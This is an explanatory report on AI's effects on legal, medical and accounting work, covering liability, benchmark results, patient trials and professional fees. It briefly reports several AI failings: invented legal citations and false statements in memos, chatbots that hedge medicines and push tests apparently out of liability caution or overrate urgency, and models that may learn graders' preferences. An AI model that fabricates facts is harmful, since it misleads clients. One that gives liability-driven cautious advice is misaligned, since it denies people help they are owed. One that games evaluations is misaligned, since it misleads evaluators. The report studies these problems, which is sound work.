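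Federal law could still stop AI prescribing in Utah, because the state can suspend only its own rules. The Food and Drug Administration regulates medical devices, including some software. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asks whether Nolla's system is such a device and whether an AI may prescribe at all. Doctronic's executives would not tell Perrone whether they had sought the agency's permission.

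### Who pays when AI advice is wrong

People who rely on a general chatbot bear nearly all of the loss themselves when its advice is wrong. Felicity Harber, a British taxpayer, appealed against a penalty of about £3,265 in 2023 and cited nine cases that an AI had invented. The tribunal accepted that she hadn't known they were false, but it upheld the penalty.

A business that puts a chatbot in front of its own customers has less protection. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misdescribed its refund rules, and rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for what it said. The company behind TurboTax, the American tax program, goes further by voluntarily promising to pay any penalty and interest that result from the program's calculation errors. The promise covers arithmetic, which the company can check, but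 not information the user forgot to enter. This shows that a firm can sell a guarantee without a professional's review when errors are rare and easy to identify.

Professionals who use AI remain liable for what they sign. They can pass some of the loss to their insurers, though not the fines or the damage to their reputation.

Doctronic advertised a malpractice policy that covered the AI, Fortune (2026) reported, but in its terms of service the company said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. State officials objected in May 2026 and proposed striking out the malpractice clause. Utah now bars companies in its programme from broadly disclaiming liability, and requires them to carry insurance for the AI's mistakes or show that they can cover the cost themselves.

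The $4 price leaves little room for that insurance. If a serious mistake led to an average payout of $100,000, one mistake in 25,000 renewals would use up the whole fee. To show with 95% confidence that the system is safer than that, the company would need about 75,000 renewals without a serious mistake. Until then, insurers will have to guess the risk. Many injured patients never claim, which lowers the total that insurers pay out.

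A licensed doctor's name still appears on every prescription. The state's FAQ describes this doctor as responsible and bound by the usual licensing standards. But in the agreement, the state promised not to discipline a doctor whose only role in a renewal was being the named prescriber. Patients can still sue, but it is unsettled whether the company would be liable in the way a signing doctor is. Michelle Mello, a health law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not worked this out, "mostly because they have not been asked to yet".

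A doctor stays involved in Utah, but one doctor can be responsible for a very large number of renewals. Oskowitz expects AI to let each doctor manage thousands more patients. If regulators and insurers accept that arrangement, clients could have someone to hold responsible while paying for only a few seconds of that person's time.

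## Whether AI can do a whole professional job unaided

If one doctor is responsible for thousands of prescription renewals and spends a few seconds on each, the patient depends almost entirely on the AI. That is safe only if the AI can do the job unaided, meaning alone or with a patient or client who can't judge the result. By late 2026 AI met nearly all the separate requirements of difficult legal tasks, and in some tests it gave better written medical advice than doctors. But it completed a much smaller share of whole jobs, and members of the public got much less help from it than its scores when tested alone suggested.

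### A legal task with 57 requirements

In May 2026 Harvey, a company that sells AI to law firms, published the Legal Agent Benchmark, a set of about 1,250 tasks of the kind a partner gives a junior lawyer. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes one about the takeover of a fictional software company for $458 million. Some of the company's contracts have clauses that take effect if it gets a new owner. The AI receives a short instruction and a folder containing eight important contracts and other, less relevant files. It has to find the clauses, rate the risk each one poses to the deal and write a memo for the board.

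Other AI models then grade the memo against 57 requirements written by experts. One requirement is to notice that a licence stops being exclusive after the takeover, and another is to add up the financial exposure. The AI passes only if the memo meets all 57. Harvey says it scores this way because a memo that covers eight of ten risks is dangerously incomplete, since a missing risk could change the price or come to light after the sale.

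Zhang and colleagues report that the best all-pass score rose from about 7% in May 2026 to 25% in October. On November 19, the testing company Vals AI published a newer run, *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), using 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came first, meeting 96.3% of the individual requirements but passing only 27.1% of the tasks, at an average of $10.55 and 29 minutes per task. Muse Ember, a cheap model from Meta, passed 25% for 12 cents a task. With 120 tasks the margin of error is about eight points either way, so their pass rates are effectively equal. Vals AI also warns that scores from its current and older versions are not comparable, so changes to the test may explain some of the rise since May.

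A memo can meet every requirement and still contain an invented fact. Artificial Analysis, another testing company, worked with Harvey on a benchmark in which the AI fails any task where it makes a false statement that would mislead the reader on a substantive point. In the late-2026 results, published as *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark*, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2 came first, passing 20.8% of tasks and meeting 94.4% of requirements. Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met more of the requirements, 96.0%, but made an average of 1.7 such false statements per task and passed only 8.9%. A client without a lawyer would probably prefer the longer, more thorough-looking memo and would have no way to spot the false parts.

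Harvey sells to lawyers, so it benefits if AI looks useful but still in need of a lawyer's supervision. No model completed a single case on another test, LegalReasonBench, which comes from micro1, the employer of Zhang and colleagues. The Vals AI and Artificial Analysis leaderboards don't include scores for human lawyers, so we can't tell from them how often a junior lawyer would meet all 57 requirements.

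### How 96% of the parts becomes 27% of the wholes

If an AI meets each of a task's n requirements with probability s, independently of the others, it meets all of them with probability sⁿ. At 95% per requirement, it would complete a task with 20 requirements 36% of the time. Harvey's tasks have about 60 requirements on average.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Whole task passed, 20 requirements | Whole task passed, 60 requirements |
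|---|---|---|
| 83% | 2% | Almost never |
| 95% | 36% | 5% |
| 96.3% | 47% | 10% |
| 99% | 82% | 55% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 94% |

The 83% in the first row is the share of requirements that the best general-purpose model met in an independent evaluation by Geng and Liu (2026), which Zhang and colleagues cite. Raising that share to 96% turns a system that almost never finishes a long task into one that sometimes does.

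Gemini 4 Argon passed 27% of its tasks, well above the 10% in the table, so its mistakes must cluster, with several in some tasks and none in others. If users knew which tasks the AI had got right, they could rely on it for those and hire a lawyer for the rest. Otherwise, someone has to check every task.

The all-pass score can make AI look worse than it is. Some of Harvey's requirements concern formatting, and a client might not notice if the AI missed one. Most people also need simpler work than a takeover memo. At 96.3% per requirement, a letter with ten requirements would meet all of them 69% of the time.

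In other ways the test is easier than a lawyer's job, because the AI receives every relevant document and doesn't have to question a client, negotiate with an opponent or persuade a judge. Of the four parts of professional work, Harvey's benchmark covers giving advice and the reading involved in fact-finding.

### What happens when the public uses a medical chatbot

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an untrained person has to supply the facts. They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten written by doctors, and asked them to imagine having the symptoms at home. Each participant named the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command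 R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

When the researchers gave the chatbots the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same chatbots named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. These people were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and worse at naming conditions.

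The transcripts show that the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition only about 69% of the time in conversation with participants, down from 95% when they were given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant's first message gave only part of the relevant information. The chatbots offered an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

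Exam questions and simulated patients, the usual tests of a medical chatbot, would not have predicted how well people did with one in the study by Bean and colleagues. Exam scores were mostly unrelated to people's results with the same chatbot, and AI models playing patients got better results than real people did.

Doctors ask questions to draw out relevant facts that patients don't mention. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new patients at an outpatient clinic, in which doctors reached the final diagnosis in 66 cases from the referral letter and the patient's history alone. This suggests that a chatbot could make most diagnoses through conversation alone if it asked the right questions, although these patients had already seen the doctor who wrote the letter.

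### Newer chatbots and cautious advice

Bean and colleagues tested models from 2024, which companies have since replaced several times. A newer trial used the Google Health app and invited 5,960 American adults to take part. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) compares a chatbot with minimal instructions to two versions designed to prepare people step by step for a doctor's visit. Independent clinicians judged the structured versions more thorough, better suited to each patient and about equally safe. Their users more often felt prepared and confident about what to ask. Better design can therefore fix some weaknesses of plain chatbots, though the trial had no group using web search, and people can feel prepared while misunderstanding their illness.

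OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, partly to advise people how urgently they should see a doctor. Researchers who tested it with written cases reported that it underestimated some emergencies, including a diabetic crisis and an asthma attack. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the test did not reflect normal use, in which people answer follow-up questions, according to Advisory Board (2026). *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) partly supports the company. It tested five newer models on 17 new cases and found that some of the apparent failure came from the format of the questions. But conversation can also make results worse, as it did in the British study.

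Chatbots can also be too cautious. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that GPT-5 recognised all 28 psychiatric emergencies, but placed only 45.5% of all 112 cases at the right level of urgency. On average, it rated cases as more urgent than they were. Overrating urgency is safer than underrating it, but a chatbot that sends people with mild problems to a doctor creates work for doctors instead of replacing them.

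*Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of how such caution affects real care, covering more than 10,000 visits to a public hospital in China. The researchers offered a random half of patients a chatbot to consult before their appointments. The chatbot warned about side effects or other risks in about 70% of its mentions of medicines, and in about 90% when the medicine was an antibiotic or a traditional Chinese remedy. It recommended diagnostic tests without reservation in 94.5% of its mentions of them. The researchers think AI companies train their models this way because a bad drug recommendation could bring a lawsuit, whereas an unnecessary test costs the company nothing.

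Only 17% of the patients with access to the chatbot used it, but the effects showed up across the whole group. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from 87%, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from 23%. Total spending did not change. Patients with access said they were less satisfied and less inclined to follow the doctor's advice. The trial doesn't show whether the patients who went without a prescription were better off. It suggests that even a chatbot with excellent medical knowledge may not recommend a treatment, which is the last step of the job.

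### AI consultations with real patients

Google has gone further than most companies in testing AI that conducts the medical consultation itself. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026), 100 patients at a Boston clinic described their problem to Google's system, AMIE, up to five days before an urgent appointment. AMIE asked questions, summarised the answers for the patient to correct and suggested possible diagnoses. A doctor watched every conversation by screen-sharing, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger, but never had to.

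Eight weeks later the researchers looked up each patient's final diagnosis. AMIE had included it in its list of possible diagnoses 90% of the time and in its top three 75% of the time. Specialists who didn't know which plans came from AI rated AMIE and the clinic's staff about equally on diagnosis and treatment safety. They thought the staff's treatment plans were more practical and better value for money.

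The staff had read AMIE's conversation and its list of possible diagnoses before seeing the patient. This may have improved the staff's work, which AMIE was compared against, and may have influenced the final diagnosis that the researchers used to score AMIE. But unlike AMIE, the staff could examine the patient.

The conditions also favoured AMIE. Clinic staff had already screened out emergencies, and the study left out mental health problems, known pregnancies and patients whose main language wasn't English. Participants had to use a computer instead of a phone. The supervising doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the conversations, according to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), which counts 98 patients instead of 100. None of the 100 conversations was dangerous, but the true rate could still be as high as 3%.

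*Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) reports a test of 120 video consultations, 30 for each of four groups. Primary care doctors scored 84% for their lists of possible diagnoses and 90% for their treatment plans, while Google's AI scored 73% and 82%. With so few consultations, chance could explain these gaps. The doctors' biggest advantages were in showing empathy, checking that patients had understood and asking about past illnesses, which are the skills patients most need in an adviser when they can't judge the advice themselves.

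### Tax returns and monthly accounts

Accounting has fewer tests than law or medicine, and the published error rates are older. In July 2025 the tax software company Column Tax gave leading models all the information they needed to complete a simplified set of American tax returns. The models got fewer than a third right. According to *TaxCalcBench* (2025), they misused tax tables, made calculation errors and misjudged who was eligible for tax breaks. Column Tax, which sells conventional tax programs that follow fixed rules, concluded that AI needs help from such programs.

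That weakness should be easy to fix, because an AI system can pass the figures to such a program. It is harder to find out what the taxpayer has left out, such as a freelance payment or a child who has moved away. Column Tax's test did not cover this step, just as Harvey's does not cover the client interview.

Bookkeeping is also difficult because a mistake in one month affects the next. In 2025 the software company Penrose had AI models close a real company's books every month for a year. The best models' books were more than 95% accurate at first, but the models left mistakes uncorrected, and the errors grew. If an AI has a 10% chance of making a lasting error each month, the chance that its books are correct after a year is 28%.

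*APEX-Accounting*, which Mercor and Ramp published in July 2026, tests AI models on this monthly work. Mercor hires experts to train and test AI, and Ramp makes finance software. Accountants wrote and solved every task, each set in a simulated company whose records stop at the end of a month. The leaderboard ranks models by the average share of requirements they meet. That measure is more like the one on which Gemini 4 Argon scored 96% than the one on which it scored 27%, so a high score would not mean that a business could use the books without checking them.

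An auditor can ignore a misplaced $5 but not a missing $5 million invoice. *Priced, not passed* (2026), a November test using synthetic data modelled on Brazil's digital tax records, therefore measures how much money AI accounting agents lose instead of relying on whether they pass. The likely loss is more useful than a pass rate to a small business deciding whether to drop its accountant.

### What counts as good enough

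Professionals make mistakes too, though people often compare AI with a perfect one. Hardeep Singh and colleagues estimated in 2014 that about 5% of American adults experience a diagnostic error in outpatient care each year. In the same year, investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, posed as taxpayers at 19 paid tax preparers' offices, and 17 calculated the wrong refund. The sample is tiny, and the preparers were mostly not certified accountants, but they did no better than the AI models in Column Tax's test.

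The largest direct comparisons between AI and doctors favour AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht et al., 2025) uses 100 real cases in which a doctor had written to a specialist for advice. Specialists judged which of thousands of possible actions would help or harm each patient. In the study's 2026 results, frontier models alone scored higher than 101 American general doctors, even when the doctors could consult an AI. The Decoder reports in *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* that OpenAI's system scored 59.0 on the company's own test in spring 2026, against 43.7 for doctors with unlimited time and web access.

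These comparisons test the advice but not the fact-finding, because in the specialist cases a doctor had already questioned the patient and written up the problem. They show that AI can give better advice than a typical general doctor once somebody competent has described the case. The British trial shows how much worse the results are when the patient has to describe it.

Many people can't get professional help at all, so for them the relevant comparison is between AI and no advice. Wu and colleagues calculated that doing nothing would carry a risk of severe harm in 37% of the specialist cases. Following an AI's recommendations carried such a risk in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, so even the worst system was safer than doing nothing. More than 80% of the AI systems' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a test.

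The 37% overstates the danger of going without advice for most people, because a doctor had already judged these cases difficult enough to need a specialist. Someone with a cold, for example, loses nothing by going without advice. Most people can also search the web, and participants in Bean and colleagues' study did at least as well that way as with a chatbot. Altman's claim that a ChatGPT doctor is better than no doctor holds only if the chatbot improves on what people would have done without it.

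For those who can afford a professional, the choice depends on the stakes, as it does when deciding whether to pay for a review. Write r_A for the chance that AI advice is seriously wrong and r_P for the same chance with a professional. If L is again the loss from a serious error and p the fee, accuracy alone justifies the fee when

(r_A − r_P) × L > p.

If an AI is wrong 10% of the time and a professional who charges $300 is wrong 5% of the time, the professional is worth hiring only when an error would cost more than $6,000. If the AI's error rate falls to 6%, the threshold rises to $30,000. The AI therefore doesn't need to be as accurate as the professional to replace paid advice on small problems.

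The error rate r_A has to include the errors that arise when a person uses the AI. If a model names the right condition 95% of the time by itself but 34% of the time when a patient uses it, its error rate for that patient is closer to 66% than to 5%.

### How fast the scores are rising

Odds, the number of passes for each failure, are a better guide to progress than percentages, which can't exceed 100. On Harvey's benchmark, the best system's odds more than quadrupled, from one pass for every 13 failures in May 2026 to one for every three in October. The table extends three trends that Zhang and colleagues report, assuming the odds keep growing at the same rate.

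| Test | What the AI must do | Earlier best score | October 2026 | When the trend reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LegalBench | Answer single legal questions | 64% (early 2023) | 89% | Early 2027 |
| Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark | Complete a long task (all-pass) | 7% (May 2026) | 25% | September 2027 |
| Legal Research Bench | Complete a research task (all-pass) | 48% (July 2026) | 55% | Mid-2028 |

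At the same rate, the best score on Harvey's benchmark would reach 99% in spring 2028. These dates are rough because each is based on two scores only a few months or years apart. Even so, the argument that lawyers are safe because AI fails three in four tasks could be out of date within a year.

Scores on a public test can also rise faster than ability. Harvey published its tasks and requirements partly so that AI companies could train on them, and a model may learn what Harvey's graders look for without getting better at legal work in general. Differences in training could help explain why Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest general models, passed only 5% of the tasks in Vals AI's November run while the far cheaper Muse Ember passed 25%. The 120 private tasks prevent a model from memorising answers, but it can still learn the style that graders look for.

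Rising scores also help the public less than they help lawyers or doctors. In the British trial, the chatbots alone named a relevant condition 95% of the time, so more medical knowledge could add at most five points. People using the chatbots did so 60 points less often. Google's newer systems try to close that gap by questioning the patient, but in the Boston study a doctor watched each conversation and corrected mistakes afterwards, and every patient then saw a member of the clinic's staff. A trial that gave patients a late-2026 model with no doctor watching, and compared their decisions with those of people who searched the web or saw a doctor, would be much better evidence about unaided AI than another exam score.

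## What has happened to legal, accounting and medical fees

There is little sign that AI has lowered fees for services checked by a professional, even though one AI system passes a quarter of Harvey's legal tasks at 12 cents each. By March 2026 American businesses were paying about 42% more for legal work than when ChatGPT appeared. Doctors' and accountants' fees have lagged behind other prices, but for reasons that began before AI could have mattered. The best-known discount that a client has won by citing AI was on a single audit.

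### Official prices since 2019

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics tracks what households pay in its consumer price index and what suppliers receive, including from businesses, in its producer price index. The table compares both with general consumer prices over the same period. The accounting row covers 22 years, so its figure can be compared with the last column of that row but not with the other rows.

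| Fees | Period | Change in fees | Change in consumer prices generally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal services for households, US | 2019 to 2025 | +25% | +26% |
| Legal work for businesses, US | December 2019 to December 2025 | +55% | +26% |
| Doctors' services, US | 2019 to 2024 | +9% | +23% |
| Certified public accountants, US | December 2003 to December 2025 | +57% | +76% |
| Court guideline rate for senior City of London solicitors | October 2021 to January 2025 | +11% | +19% |

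The British row shows a guideline rate, not a market price. Judges in England and Wales use it to decide how much of the winner's legal costs the loser should pay, and they raise it in line with an official index of legal prices. The rate rose from £512 to £566 an hour.

Households' legal fees have only kept pace with inflation, according to the bureau's figures in the *Legal Services Inflation Calculator*. Those figures may understate the rise. The bureau's consumer index rose 2.1% in 2025, while another official measure of what Americans pay for legal services, in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures* (2026), rose 6.0%.

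Fees for business work have climbed much faster. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Offices of Lawyers* (2026), they rose 4.4% a year in the five years to December 2019, 5.4% a year in the next three, and 9.7% a year in the three years after ChatGPT's release. AI may not be the cause, since law firms were partly catching up with the jump in general prices in 2021 and 2022, and they also raised junior lawyers' pay in late 2023.

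In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index*, legal fees rose 8.4% for business work, 8.3% for property work and only 3.6% for wills and probate in the year to March 2026. Cheap competition may be holding down the price of wills, which are among the easiest legal jobs to do with a template or a chatbot. But the index for wills did not move from February to December 2025, which suggests that firms seldom revise these prices. The slower rise also isn't common to all the legal work households buy, since property fees rose almost as fast as business fees.

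Lawyers mostly change their prices at the start of the year. The overall legal index rose 6.5% between December 2025 and February 2026. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Industry* (2026), prices charged by lawyers' offices barely moved between June and October. The next big round of changes is due in January 2027, so these figures would not include a price cut prompted by this autumn's AI models.

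Doctors' fees fell about 11% relative to other prices between 2019 and 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics index republished in *Physicians' services priced at $20 in 1935*. Much of this fall was due to politics. Medicare assigns points to each service a doctor provides, and it paid $36.04 per point in 2019 but $32.35 in 2025 because Congress does not tie the amount to inflation. Many private insurers base their own fees on Medicare's. The bureau recorded almost no change in doctors' prices between April and August 2026, when they were about 2% higher than in February 2025.

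Overall, medical fees have been rising a little faster. In the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Consumer Price Index for All Urban Consumers* (2026), the category for medical professionals, which includes dentists and opticians, rose 3.9% in the year to the first half of 2026, after 2.5% the year before.

Accountants' fees also fell about 11% relative to other prices, but over 22 years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Tax software and online bookkeeping spread in that time and may have held fees down. If so, two decades of good software produced only a slow, modest decline in real fees.

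### Rates and revenue at law firms

Thomson Reuters, which sells research tools and AI software to lawyers, collects quarterly figures from large and midsize American law firms. Its main price measure is the worked rate, the average hourly price a firm agrees with its clients after discounts. The figures below come from Thomson Reuters' *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025), *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026) and *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026).

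| Change from a year earlier | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q1 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worked rate | +7.4% | +7.1% | +7.0% |
| Demand (hours worked for clients) | +3.9% | +3.3% | +2.7% |
| Hours per lawyer | +0.4% | +0.4% | −0.4% |
| Direct expenses, mainly lawyers' pay | +8.5% | +8.2% | +8.1% |
| Overhead expenses | +7.5% | +7.2% | +8.3% |

Thomson Reuters calls hours per lawyer "productivity". A tool that let a lawyer finish the same job in half the time would lower this number, so the figure does not show whether AI makes lawyers more efficient.

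The Am Law 100, the hundred law firms with the largest revenue, raised their rates 9.8% in the first quarter of 2026, well above the average for the whole group. This roughly fits Zhang and colleagues' pricing model, which predicts that premium firms will raise their rates as price-sensitive clients leave. A boom in the deals those firms handle would also raise their rates.

Thomson Reuters' *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026), published in August, reports another steep rise in rates and puts demand on course for its strongest year since 2021. In January, however, Thomson Reuters' *2026 Report on the State of the US Legal Market* (2026) had warned that many companies' chief lawyers planned large spending cuts and that forecasts pointed to a contraction by mid-year. Companies' stated plans to spend less on lawyers were a poor guide to what they did next.

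Large American firms' revenue grew by an average of 12.4% in the first half of 2026. Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* attributes the growth to record rate increases, strong demand and higher productivity. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that AI created some of the extra work and that clients have been paying more slowly. The worked rate is what clients agreed to pay, so it will overstate what firms receive if some clients later dispute their bills.

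In 2025 the revenue of the Am Law 100 rose 13% while their lawyers' hours hardly grew. Revenue per hour therefore rose roughly 13%, more than even a 9.8% rate increase would explain. Fixed fees could account for part of the gap. If a firm charges $20,000 for a job and AI cuts the work from 40 hours to 30, its income per hour rises from $500 to $667 and the client saves nothing. Success fees, mergers between firms and better bill collection would also raise revenue per hour, and the revenue totals don't show how much each contributed.

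Rising costs help explain why no firm has cut prices. Competition forces a firm to pass on a saving only once its rivals have made the same saving, and so far costs have risen faster than rates. Thomson Reuters lists technology and knowledge management among the fastest-growing overheads, so AI is currently an extra expense. Lawyers' pay has been rising too.

Large British firms are growing as well. *Top 10 march on but clouds on horizon for other big firms* (Rose, 2026) reports a survey by the accounting firm PwC in which the top 100 firms continued to grow and the ten largest pulled further ahead. PwC warned that new kinds of competitor may be a "strategic blind spot". If so, the firms are unlikely to have cut their fees in response to those competitors.

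### Why a higher average rate may not mean dearer work

As the example of takeovers and routine contracts showed, a firm's average rate can rise simply because its mix of work changes. To separate that effect from dearer identical work, suppose s is the share of a firm's hours that goes to one type of work, and r is the hourly rate for it. Adding up over all types of work, with a prime for the new values,

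change in average rate = Σ s(r′ − r) + Σ r′(s′ − s).

The first sum is the effect of charging more for the same work, and the second is the effect of a changed mix. Thomson Reuters publishes only their total.

A firm that splits its hours equally between contracts at $700 an hour and takeovers at $1,300 charges an average of $1,000. That average rises 7% if the firm raises both rates by 7%, or if it leaves both rates unchanged and contracts shrink to about 38% of its hours. The index would record the same increase in both cases.

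In the third quarter of 2025, Thomson Reuters found that large corporate clients were shifting work to firms with lower rates, mostly those ranked 101 to 200 by revenue. This lowered the average rate across all firms. If the work that left the top firms was their cheapest, it also raised the average rate at those firms without any change in their prices.

The average rate also depends on which lawyers do the work, but that mix has shifted toward those who usually charge less. In the second quarter of 2026 the hours of equity partners, who share in the firm's profits and are usually its most expensive lawyers, fell slightly, while those of associates and other partners rose. If equity partners charged $1,500 an hour and everyone else $900, a fall in the equity partners' share of the hours from 25% to 22% would lower the average rate by nearly 2%. For the average to still rise 7%, every lawyer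 would have to charge about 9% more.

The government's index is a partial check, because the bureau tries to track the price of the same service over time. Its index for all legal services rose 7.5% in the year to March 2026, close to Thomson Reuters' 7.0%, so most of the market-wide increase is probably a real rise in rates. The comparison doesn't show how much of the premium firms' larger increase comes from a changed mix.

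Neither measure covers the total bill for a job, which is the price that matters most to a client, and no published index tracks that bill for identical jobs. Rising rates therefore do not rule out cheaper contract work. Business legal rates rose 42% between December 2022 and March 2026, so a job would need to take about 30% fewer hours to cost what it did at the start. AI could plausibly have saved that much time on document review and none on a trial. Total spending on large firms is growing by over 12% a year, so if their individual jobs are getting cheaper, clients must be buying many more of them.

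### One audit, and the wider accounting market

KPMG International, which coordinates KPMG's national accounting firms, got a lower fee for its own audit. The Financial Times reported that it told its auditor, Grant Thornton's British firm, that AI had made the work cheaper and the fee should fall, and threatened to find another auditor. The fee fell from $416,000 for 2024 to $357,000 for 2025, a cut of 14%.

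Few clients could negotiate like this. Most companies can't judge the quality of an audit even after buying it, but KPMG sells audits and knows what goes into one. It could also credibly threaten to switch auditors, because its coordinating body has fairly simple accounts that many firms could audit. A bank with thousands of subsidiaries has perhaps three or four possible auditors. KPMG's own clients can now make the same argument to it, which could eventually matter more than the $59,000 it saved.

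The evidence that AI lowered the cost is also thin. The two sides bargained over a saving that KPMG asserted, and an auditor may cut its price to keep a well-known client whether or not the work has become quicker. Even if AI caused the whole 14% cut, that is close to the size of an ordinary discount, and the audit still cost six figures.

Such discounts have not spread far enough to show up in official prices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' index for financial auditing fell 0.3% between January and May 2026. The real fall was larger, because producer prices across the American economy rose 6.5% in the year to May, according to the bureau's *Producer Price Indexes* (2026). Companies agree audit fees months before the work starts, so discounts won in 2026 may not have reached the index yet.

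Accounting is the only one of the three professions whose official price index has recently dropped. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Producer Price Index by Commodity* (2026) shows prices for accounting services falling 1.7% between February and May 2026, while producer prices generally rose about 3%. Tax work fell most, with accountants' prices for tax preparation and planning down 2.5% over the same months, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Offices of Certified Public Accountants* (2026). But tax work is seasonal, and prices may simply ease after the April filing deadline. A seasonally adjusted version was flat from May to September.

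Trade surveys suggest that tax preparation fees are rising quickly. CPA Trendlines' *Tax Prep Billing Rates Lift Busy Season 2026* (2026) reports that rates for tax preparation and planning were rising 10.8% a year, compared with 4.5% for tax and accounting fees overall. CPA Trendlines' *Outlook 2026* cites a study by a tax preparers' association that found the average base price of a federal return rose 45.7% in two years, from $162 to about $236. The base price excludes any extra charges for a state return or a complicated case.

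The association's figures come from members who choose to answer, and different members may answer each year, so the 45.7% rise probably exaggerates the increase for returning clients. Firms may also have raised their prices before the season and charged less for work in the quieter period after it, in which case both sources could be right. Neither source shows any sign that AI has made paid preparers cheap.

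A shortage of accountants is one reason accounting firms have not cut their fees. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2022 that more than 300,000 American accountants and auditors had left their jobs in two years. Understaffed firms can use AI to get through the work they already have, and they don't need to cut prices to attract more.

Free options for filing taxes have also shrunk. Nearly 300,000 people used the Internal Revenue Service's free filing program, Direct File, in 2025, but the government closed it before the 2026 season. Software that files a simple return costs almost nothing to copy, but the price users paid still depended on who chose to supply it.

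### How AI note-taking can raise a medical bill

Many American doctors now use an AI scribe, a program that listens to the consultation and drafts the medical record. The scribe saves typing, but it can also raise the bill, because the record determines how much the doctor may charge.

Medicare and most private insurers pay for office visits by level. The doctor chooses the level by either the time spent or how complex the medical decisions were, and the written record has to justify the choice. A follow-up for one stable long-term illness usually counts as level 3. If the doctor deals with two such illnesses and makes a decision about a prescription drug, the visit counts as level 4. In 2025 Medicare paid roughly $90 for a level 3 visit and $125 for a level 4 visit.

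Suppose a patient comes in about her diabetes, and the doctor also asks about her blood pressure and decides to keep her on the same tablets. A tired doctor writing the note might record only the diabetes. An AI scribe records both, which moves the visit from level 3 to level 4. The care is the same, but the payment rises by $35, of which a Medicare patient who has met her deductible pays $7. If visits were evenly split between the two levels and 10% of all visits moved up, total payments would grow by about 3%.

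Scribes can also increase what the government pays the private insurers that cover about half of Medicare's patients. It pays these insurers more for members with more recorded illnesses, so a scribe that records a condition the doctor would have left out can bring the insurer extra money for a whole year.

Evidence that this happens on a large scale is still limited. Riverside Health, a hospital group in Virginia, reported that its doctors' billing points rose 11% after it adopted a scribe, and that they recorded 14% more of the illnesses that affect insurers' payments. Riverside had no control group, and other changes in the same period could have contributed. Jay Holmgren and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, compared doctors who adopted a scribe with doctors who did not. Adopters gained about 1.8 billing points a week, worth around $3,000 a year at Medicare's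 prices. Insurers did not refuse more of their claims.

The San Francisco doctors also saw about 0.8 more patients a week, which could account for most of those extra points. If so, most of the extra income came from using the saved time to treat more patients, rather than from charging more for the same visit. The study is therefore stronger evidence that scribes bring in revenue than that they inflate charges.

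Where charges do rise, some of the increase may be justified, since doctors who kept poor records were not billing for all the work they could have. The official price index will miss the increase either way, because it tracks the price of each level of visit, and those prices stay the same when patients move from one level to the next. In law, by contrast, the average rate can exaggerate the rise in price.

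Insurers have begun to respond. In 2025 Cigna announced that it would pay for some high-level visits as if they were one level lower unless the doctor's records justified the claim. Presumably, doctors will use AI to write appeals and insurers will use it to read them. Litigation is similar, in that cheaper documents on both sides don't necessarily make a case cheaper.

Medicare has tried to claim a share of doctors' efficiency gains. For 2026 it cut the points it assigns for a doctor's work by 2.5% on most services not priced by time, reasoning that doctors get faster with experience and better technology. Office visits were exempt. The dollar amount per point also rose by about 3.3% for most doctors that year, so payment for the affected work hardly changed. A government payer can take back savings by rule, without waiting for competition, but it faces lobbying from doctors.

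### What the cheapest suppliers charge

Low-priced checked services exist, and some use AI heavily. The table compares a few of their published prices with those of a conventional or better-known competitor.

| Service | Low-cost supplier | Conventional or larger competitor |
|---|---|---|
| Reminder letter for an unpaid business debt, England | £2 (Garfield AI) | A few pounds from a bulk debt-recovery firm |
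| Video visit with a doctor, after an AI has taken the history | $39 (Doctronic) | $49 (Amazon One Medical, 2025) |
| Acne treatment, prescribed online | From $4.99 a subscription (Nolla Health) | $29 for one consultation by message (Amazon One Medical, 2025) |
| Simple federal tax return | Free (several tax programs) | About $236 (average base price of a paid preparer) |

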